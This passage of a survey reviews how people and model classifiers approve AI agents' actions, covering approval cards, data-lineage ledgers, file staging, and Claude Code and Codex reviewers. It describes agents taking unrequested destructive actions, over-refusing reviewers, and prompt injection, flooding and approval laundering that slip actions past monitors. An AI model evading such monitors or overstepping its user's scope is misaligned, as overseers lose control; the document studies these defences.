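The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw only the description and 16% when they saw the card. Of these 103 refusals, 88 objected to dummy text, such as "<report placeholder>", that the researchers had used for the contents of messages. Without those 88, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The dummy text does not explain the higher catch rate, which would still have been 92% if every refusal of a dangerous request that mentioned the dummy text were counted as a miss. The false refusals do show that a fuller display gives an approver more to object to, including things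 that are odd but harmless.

Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, in sharp contrast to the simulated approver who trusted the narration. The explanation seems to do little harm to a model approver's decisions if the facts are beside it. Its effect on people is an open question, and collapsing the explanation, as Agent Step-Up does, is a reasonable precaution until somebody tests it.

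### A second device and a flood of requests

Using a separate phone had no measurable benefit in these experiments. Agent Step-Up and an identical card on the agent's own computer produced the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. This option gave a fairly careful approver one less chance to make a mistake later, but a careless approver who ticked it also let through everything it covered.

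This null result follows from the simulated attacker controlling the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. Someone who expects an attacker to take over the whole computer still has good reason to want a separate device. The phone's signature also lets the company prove to outsiders which action was approved. A developer who trusts the machine but not the agent gains less from using the phone.

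Flooding remains a problem for any approver who makes mistakes, because a hijacked agent can send many dangerous requests and needs only one approval. Without limits, flooding succeeded every time against a simulated approver who read the main parts of the card. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under Agent Step-Up's default limits, which allow one open request per session and lock the agent out after three refusals.

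A short calculation gives nearly the same result. If an approver misses each dangerous request with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

An approver who misses one in five bad requests has a 49% chance of approving at least one if there are three attempts, and a 99.9% chance if there are thirty. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, and at that rate at least one of three attempts would almost always get through. Even an approver who catches 98% would let at least one of three through about 6% of the time. Limits on the number of requests are therefore worth having, but they help most when the approver is already good. None of the seven mechanisms in which the researchers could measure flooding limited the number of requests within a run. Asking less often is a separate remedy, covered in a later section.

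### The same idea in a browser

An attacker may control the page that determines what a browser agent's click does. A button labelled "Save draft" can submit a hidden form that transfers money, and if the approval prompt copies that label, the user sees a request to save a draft. The attacker doesn't need to hijack the agent, which may just have pressed the button that matched the user's instruction.

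In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that checks the form itself instead of relying on its label. Before the agent submits anything, trusted code finds where the form will send its data, who the recipient is and how much money is involved. The browser displays these facts on a card in its own frame, where the web page cannot cover or restyle them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice. It also compares the recipient and the amount with the user's typed instruction. The card shows a warning if the user never mentioned them, or asked only for something to be read or summarised.

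Binding matters especially here because a page can change while the user is reading. In one test, the page showed the correct payee until the user approved, then switched to another as the form was sent. The browser checks the outgoing request against the approved recipient and amount, and stops it if either has changed. Message text is not on the paper's lists of what this check covers, so a page could apparently change a message after approval without triggering the check.

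The researchers tried the browser with several models on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks.

| | No prompt | Prompt based on the button's label | Card based on the real form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 80% | 77% | 78% |

A prompt that repeated the page's own label was almost useless, while the card stopped every attack without visibly disrupting ordinary tasks. Most of the models were old by late 2026, but this matters little for the card because the check happens after the model has decided what to do. The paper is inconsistent about some basic details, such as whether there were 24 scenarios or ten, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 72% and 0%.

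A bigger limitation is that the approver was again a simple program, which refused every action the browser had marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the browser marked all the attacks that reached it, and a browser that blocked marked actions without asking anyone would have done as well. A user who ignored the warning would have lost the money. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people could measure the real catch rate.

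The legitimate tasks were also unusually easy to recognise, because either they involved no outside recipient or the user's instruction gave the recipient and the amount, as in "pay $20" to a named payee. The owner of the small company is more likely to write "pay this month's invoices". That instruction does not include the invoices' account numbers, so the browser would show the same warning for a genuine payment and a forged one. The owner would see both account numbers exactly as they will be used, but would still need to know where each one came from.

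## Showing where the data came from and what will follow

An approver can see an action exactly as it will run and still be misled about it. Suppose, as in the central example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the owner of the small company asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing injected instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to email the file to the auditor. A card generated from the tool call would accurately show a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but the email would still break the owner's rule because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

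The paper calls this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is visible in the action itself. The owner could catch this cumulative violation by opening the attachment, but that won't always work. For example, a table of figures doesn't show that the figures came from a confidential source.

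Checking items separately can also miss a violation that arises only when they are combined. In *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), several agents each contributed part of a protected record, and another agent joined the parts and proposed sending the result to a forbidden destination. Software that checked the parts one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while software that checked them together let through none. Both allowed 459 of 480 legitimate uses. The researchers constructed these cases to isolate the problem, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary work.

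### From recorded events to a verdict

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a remedy called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which keeps its own history of the agent's work and does not use the agent's account of it. The design assumes that an attacker may control the documents and emails the agent reads but cannot change the user's rules, the recorder or the software that lets actions run.

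The recorder writes an event for every tool call. Each event contains the operation, its actual arguments, the files or accounts involved, the effects the recorder observed and references to where the data came from. A tracker uses these events to maintain the lineage of each file, which is a record of the earlier data and steps behind it. When a step reads files z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the tracker applies this rule:

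L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the recorded ancestry of z. A new file inherits the ancestry of every file that the step read. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a list of suppliers before writing `report.csv`, the ancestry of `report.csv` includes both, even if nothing from the supplier list ended up in it. The rule is deliberately cautious because software that kept only the inputs it classified as relevant could drop a sensitive one.

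Knowing that the file came from the raw rows can't alone settle the invoice case, since a genuine table of totals would come from them too. The monitor, the part of the ledger that judges actions, must also check how the agent produced the file from those rows. The owner's instruction allows adding the rows up but not selecting and copying them.

Before the email goes out, the monitor predicts its effect, which here is that raw invoice rows will reach the auditor. It then returns one of three verdicts:

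- unknown, if the record is too incomplete to judge the action
- violation, if the predicted effect breaks one of the user's rules
- allowed, in all other cases

The monitor looks for gaps in the record first, so missing evidence never counts as a sign of safety.

The approval screen quotes the owner's instruction word for word. Below that, it shows the file's history, the exact action awaiting approval and a statement that connects them, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The owner can open the events that support this statement. The screen leaves the owner to judge whether the email breaks the instruction. A separate gate can use the same evidence to block actions without asking anyone.

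### What reviewers did with the history

The researchers tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
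| The above and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which lowered harmful approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The ledger reorganised those facts without adding any. Adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger may well help, but the study is too small to rule out that it makes no difference.

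People also refused more harmless requests as the screens became more detailed. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, as assumed earlier, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 31 more harmful requests and block about 578 more harmless ones at the study's rates. If a harmful request does 50 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the change is worthwhile, although reviewers would spend about 47 more hours deciding.

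The benefit could be smaller in ordinary work, because half the requests in the study were harmful and such requests are normally far rarer. Even reviewers who saw only the short description refused 45% of harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%, although the two studies used different tasks.

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. The researchers suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that reviewers may need to see each step. The ledger should have been most useful for these requests, because they were the hardest to reconstruct by hand.

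A clearer history can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review a browser agent's trace, its displayed record of steps and reasons. In the first study, people asked the agent how much an annual aquarium pass would save a family. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate, which only three of the six people noticed.

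The researchers then built a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant screenshots. They tested it on 12 employees of a technology company, who each judged four finished answers with the new display and four with an ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
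| Average confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster but did not catch more of them. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose slightly because they no longer rejected correct ones. With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes no effect, and the interval for false confidence barely excludes it.

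The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, based on the agent's own trace. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The ledger takes its statements from recorded events, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. This difference in sources might explain why only the first display increased false confidence, but the studies also had different tasks. The ledger study never showed people a wrong statement, and according to the paper, a confident but mistaken summary could cause the same overreliance.

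People can also check an agent's work extensively and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents and found that they ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An approval screen could help by showing which check would reveal a defect, such as comparing `report.csv` with the original rows.

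### When the record has gaps

The ledger can warn people only about violations that its monitor detects. In a separate test, the monitor was tested on 120 harmful actions and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Its recall was 89.2%, counting the unknowns as misses. It detected 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two.

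The researchers then used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Two agents built on small language models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks when the gate was on.

More detailed tests on one of the agents show which parts of the monitor matter.

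| Version of the monitor, or condition | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | Runs with harm (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 | 18 |
| No memory of combined effects | 16 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's rules | 30 | 27 |
| Full monitor against adapted attacks | 60 | 12 |
| Full monitor with partial records | 51 | 8 |

With partial records, the monitor detected far fewer violations, but harm rose only slightly because the gate blocked anything it couldn't judge. This also blocked legitimate work, lowering its completion rate to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% with full records and 86.7% with no gate. The paper suggests sending unknown cases to a person and telling them what evidence is missing. This would save some legitimate work, but an attacker who can create gaps in the record could then choose which requests reach a tired reviewer.

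The software that runs the agents should keep the record, because agents can get it wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on divided records, the lineage recorded by the runtime was complete in all 480 test workflows. Usable lineage is necessary even when no data is missing. When they split a record among as many agents as possible, their software couldn't identify the record in 19 of 168 workflows, even though every field was still available. Their system let these unresolved actions proceed, whereas the ledger's gate would have blocked them.

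Lineage can also become too broad to be useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs influenced a language model's output, so security software has to assume that all of them did. Once an agent has read one confidential file, everything it writes afterward may be marked confidential, even a lunch invitation. Security researchers call this label creep. An approver would learn as little from the resulting warnings as from a prompt for every shell command.

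Better system design reduces label creep but can't eliminate it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks divided among agents, without using real language models. Sensitive marks spread less when agents could communicate directly, when there were more agents, or when only certain agents could use sensitive tools. However, the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even in the best arrangement, marks spread to some later steps, so the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove them.

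Removing marks risks removing a correct one. *Sightline* (2026) tested software that estimates which inputs flowed into each of an agent's tool calls and keeps only their marks. On one small model, it removed half of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the marks on almost all data from attacks, and a policy that blocked actions with untrusted marks stopped all 34 attack calls. However, half the unnecessary warnings would remain, and an attacker could look for flows that the software tends to miss.

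### What an approved command starts

The approver also needs to know what will happen after the command begins, because one command can start others. `npm run build`, a common command for building a JavaScript project, runs whatever script the project specifies. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared two projects in which this command was identical. The script wrote a file in both projects, but in one it also made a network request.

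Suppose the company allows builds to write files but forbids them to use the network. A prompt that shows only `npm run build` looks the same whether the build only writes files or also uses the network, so the approver has no basis for allowing one and refusing the other. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if two requests give the approver identical information but require different answers, no decision rule can reliably get both right.

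Much of the missing information was available before the command ran. The researchers compared approval records with the observed effects in 111 cases, most of them from test projects, and sorted the effects into broad kinds such as file changes and network use. The original records omitted at least one kind of effect in 40 cases. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and reading the project's files reduced it to 13. In the 11 cases from public software projects, the counts were 10, 2 and 0.

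These comparisons were retrospective, so the researchers also tested predictions they had fixed in advance. They chose 18 workflows from new projects, and 17 of the workflows ran far enough to observe. Adding the predictions to the approval records reduced omitted effects from ten to three.

The drawback was that the test policy required an extra approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In nine of them, the command did nothing beyond what general knowledge of it would have suggested. A stricter rule, which the researchers tried only afterwards, cut the extra approvals to seven but did not require one in two of the seven cases where a simpler record had omitted an effect. People tire of prompts quickly, so a policy that triggers one almost every time could easily cancel out the benefit of better information.

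Predictions are also less reliable when someone is trying to hide an effect. When the researchers rewrote the network script in five ways, their software blocked three versions and allowed two. The broad categories are another limitation, because "network" covers both downloading a standard library and uploading a customer list. The study measured what approval records contained, not how people responded to them. None of the 40 incomplete records met its full standard for proving that an approval had failed to cover what ran.

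### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Software doesn't have to predict an effect that it can observe and undo. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the file-damage reports discussed earlier, built YoloFS, a system that sits between an agent and the computer's files. The agent works as if it were changing the real files, but YoloFS stages the changes, keeping them separate until the user accepts them.

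Suppose an agent builds a project that contains a malicious component. The component's script tries to read the user's SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers, and to modify the settings that run whenever the user opens a shell. YoloFS treats these actions differently:

1. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user whether it may read that particular file.
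2. Changing the settings can be undone, so YoloFS stages the change without asking.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed and any access it blocked.
4. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again without the malicious component.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files.

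The prompt in the first step names the file and the operation, so the user doesn't have to work out which files a build command might read. The rule applies whichever program tries to open the file. YoloFS accepts permission decisions and final approval only from the user, so a hijacked agent can't approve its own changes. Returning to a snapshot doesn't erase the abandoned changes from the history, so the user can still see what the agent undid.

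Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command caused hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. The commands ranged from readable scripts to compiled programs without source code. Claude Code, running on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command, not the damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects without being specifically told to look for it.

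In the other three projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. In another project, an installer overwrote the configuration, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". YoloFS kept these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them. But the experiment had no human reviewers, and reassurance like the agent's might persuade a reviewer to accept the damage.

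The eight successful reversals also depended on an honest agent. A hijacked agent could see the same list and leave the damage in place. The protection against such an agent comes from YoloFS's control over file access and the user's final review.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed about 99% of the tasks either way. Codex also interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. These counts cover only interruptions while the agent was working, not the final review.

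That review could be long. In a performance test based on developing the Linux kernel, the final step applied more than 100,000 files. Nobody would read them individually, so the user would need a summary that software produced from the recorded changes. If the agent wrote the summary, the user would again be relying on the agent's account to make the decision.

Staging covers only changes that pass through YoloFS. If the developer's agent tells a separate database server to delete the supposed test copy, the server carries out the deletion itself, so YoloFS can't hold it back. Software can hold the invoice email as a draft and show its contents and lineage, but nobody can recall the rows once the auditor has read them.

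## Letting a second model decide without reading the agent's account

A model can review thousands of actions without getting tired, but if it judges them from the agent's explanations, the agent can mislead the model much as it can mislead a person. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, now the default approver, therefore never receives those explanations. It decides mainly from the user's requests and the exact commands the agent is trying to run.

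### From tool call to verdict

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away. The classifier doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control and because routine coding would otherwise have to wait for a second model. Claude Code also suspends the user's broadest allow rules in auto mode. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, would let the agent run almost anything unreviewed.

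The classifier reviews an action in up to two steps. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the quick check would block the action, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons before giving a final verdict. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have refused 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. The second step also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate on 52 real cases of overeagerness from 6.6% to 17%.

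After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block, so a mistaken refusal usually adds one retry. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and approve one. If repeated blocks reach the limit in an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, Claude Code now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with other work. At launch, it ended the run.

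### What the classifier can't see

Suppose the developer from the first section works in auto mode when the agent tries to delete the supposed test database.

| Text in the session | Does the classifier read it? |
|---|---|
| The user's request to find out why the tests run slowly | Yes |
| The command that would delete the database | Yes |
| The agent's description: "Remove leftover test database" | No |
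| The agent's message: "This is a test copy, so deleting it is safe" | No |
| Output of the commands that led the agent to the database | No |
| CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project | Yes |

The user never mentioned a database. By default, the classifier should block deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It doesn't need information about whether the database is a test copy, because it should block the deletion either way until the user names the database.

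Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. In the earlier example of a file containing a request for stored secrets "for validation", the classifier would see only an attempt to send secrets to an outside address, which the user never requested. The agent still reads the file, so a separate program scans tool outputs for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds any.

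Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Including the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when given only the tool calls, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested model approvers that read the requesting agent's arguments, and its results support withholding the agent's account. The approvers reviewed data-protection proposals, code and research reports, all with flaws that justified refusal. In runs where the researchers had told the requesting agent to deceive, the approver agreed 43% of the time if the transcript contained a false claim and 27% if it didn't. This is only an association, because the researchers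 did not assign false claims at random. The rates were 48% and 16% for data protection, but 48% and 44% for code. In the code reviews, approvers often repeated as fact a claim about the deployed system that they could not confirm from their materials.

Smith and colleagues did randomise the instruction to deceive, and it raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points. Runs with the instruction continued after a refusal, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision, so part of the increase may come from the extra chances for approval.

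Claude Code doesn't remove all of the agent's account. The agent writes the tool calls, and a call can include prose, such as a comment in a script. Somebody other than the user may have written CLAUDE.md. The agent can also delegate work to a subagent, which treats the main agent's instructions as the user's request, so whatever the main agent asked for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, and the subagent's work before the main agent reads the result.

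Anthropic is also moving the review onto its own servers for many sessions. Its documentation specifies the classifier's inputs only for reviews that Claude Code requests itself.

### The price of leaving things out

If the agent asks to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against prompt injection.

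The classifier can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text is in an earlier tool call, but there is no such call for a script that came with the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

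With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated container, showed the approver what had changed, and undid the changes if it refused. The harm rate fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The agent and approver models stayed the same, so the improvement came from the evidence the approver saw. Because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, their experiment tests auto mode's design more than Anthropic's model.

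### Remarks that pass for consent

The 17% miss rate at launch amounts to about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but found something in the session that looked like permission. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, and the classifier allowed it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

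Removing the agent's account can't prevent this kind of error, because the misleading words are the user's own. Anthropic has since published stricter rules for what counts as approval. "You can force-push" no longer clears a block, because the user must also name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user says. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These rules address the right problem, but the classifier is still a language model interpreting a conversation and may misapply them.

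The classifier can also lose track of the user's restrictions. It should enforce "don't push" until the user lifts it, but it rereads the restriction from the conversation at each check. In a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message, leaving the classifier with no restriction to enforce. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### The August 2026 evaluations

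Before making auto mode the default for most plans, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its environment. Apollo then tested it again. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, the results are good evidence that the classifier did more than memorise examples. Anthropic didn't report how the changes affected false refusals.

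With a 7% miss rate, the earlier formula for repeated requests would give a hijacked agent about a 20% chance of at least one success in three attempts and about a 77% chance in twenty. Three and twenty are the numbers of blocks after which Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These figures may be too high, because repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several agents.

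| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help and left it almost nothing to catch. Codex's reviewer seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test therefore shows that the Claude agents were much harder to hijack, but not which company has the better reviewer. The attackers had also developed their scenarios against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared.

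In the earlier comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval, but both rates are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. If those systems flagged one mode more readily than the other, the gap across all sessions could be different.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove code branches. Many requests were vague, and permitted targets sat beside forbidden ones with very similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

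| Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The exemption for file edits explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects instead, because that was the tool it had left, not because it was trying to evade review. The test environment made such edits unusually common, but real projects also keep settings in files that control running systems. Anthropic argues that developers can undo an edit, but that doesn't help if the edit takes effect before anyone looks at it.

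The choice of cases explains more of the difference. Anthropic's 52 actions had already seemed wrong to someone, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed theirs at the edge of what the user had allowed. They don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%, so it offered little protection for requests like these.

The test also labelled some actions as forbidden under rules nobody had stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the same 128 tasks in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions their own agents submitted. But of the 143 such actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example,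 a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

This doesn't fully justify the classifier's decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. A reviewer that followed this policy strictly would have blocked many of the vague cases, but also many actions the user wanted.

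Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, original request | Catch rate, limits stated | False refusal rate, original request | False refusal rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 74–80% | 10% | 3% |
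| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, Claude Code's and Qwen Code's reviewers refused harmless actions more often than out-of-scope ones, and Codex's refused both about equally often. Their approval was therefore no evidence that an action was allowed. With a sentence stating the limits added to the request, approval by Claude Code's classifier would lower a 1% risk of an out-of-scope action to about 0.08%. The agents also behaved better with that sentence, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

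The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, and real users would state their limits less completely. The samples were also small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. Its classifier missed 13 of them in the original runs, then 10 and 16 in two repetitions, so its verdict on the same action can change from one attempt to the next.

### Reviewers that read more

OpenAI's Auto-review relies first on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for approval. According to OpenAI, the reviewer replaces the person only when the agent asks to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent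 found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused actions.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering, but Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

In December 2025, Google's security team described a separate model that checks each action after Chrome's browser agent has planned it and can veto any that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the agent revises its plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

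| Reviewer | What it reviews | Does it read text from files or web pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Most shell commands, network use and external tools | Not from tool outputs |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to leave the sandbox | Yes, in shortened tool outputs; it can also run read-only queries |
| Chrome's reviewer | Each action the agent proposes | No raw web content, only data about the proposed action |

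Keeping web content out of the input to Chrome's reviewer makes it harder for a hostile page to influence the reviewer directly. The browser must then describe each click accurately without repeating the button's label, because the label would pass the page's words to the reviewer.

Codex's reviewer could check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's can't. Yang and colleagues tested whether this helps by giving several models the same 227 actions with and without tool outputs. When the requests didn't state their limits, the outputs made no clear difference, with miss rates of 58% without them and 62% with them. When the requests did state their limits, the outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The miss rate fell most for job cancellations, from 60% to 4%, because only the outputs showed who owned each job.

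None of those outputs contained hostile instructions to the reviewer, so the experiment measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic's choice seems better when the agent reads web pages or other people's files, and OpenAI's when it works mostly with trusted internal systems. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged the possible damage to be small or reversible.

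### When the reviewer comes from the same company

Claude Code and Codex normally use a reviewer model from the same company as the agent, and in Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. Related models may make the same mistakes. If an agent thinks a request can reasonably be read as permission to delete a colleague's files, the reviewer may read it the same way. Hiding the agent's reasoning doesn't help if the reviewer would reason the same way on its own.

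Replacing the reviewer didn't solve the problem in Yang's test. Across nine models from several companies, miss rates on the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%, and the setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still blocked 30% of the permitted ones. Missing information seems to have mattered more than whether the reviewer and agent were related models, although no experiment isolated the effect of relatedness by pairing each agent with both a related and an unrelated reviewer.

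A stronger reviewer from the same company didn't reliably help either. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer every request that reached the second step, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. So Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but false refusals on a set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Much of the favourable evidence also comes from companies with a product to sell. Anthropic ran or commissioned the August evaluations, and OpenAI measured its own reviewer. The independent tests are less favourable. But they focus on ambiguous requests and include no attacker trying to fool the reviewer, so they can't confirm or refute the vendors' results on prompt injection.

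A misaligned agent would be a harder test for any of these reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, because such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier is less exposed to misleading requests, but it has a similar gap because it doesn't review ordinary edits to project files.

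## Checking the agent's claims against independent sources

A reviewer that never sees the agent's claim "This is a test copy, so deleting it is safe" can't be misled by it, but still doesn't know whether the database is a test copy. An independent check can test the claim against a source the agent doesn't control. As the supplier example showed, even an imperfect check can change the odds of harm when the agent's explanation doesn't change them.

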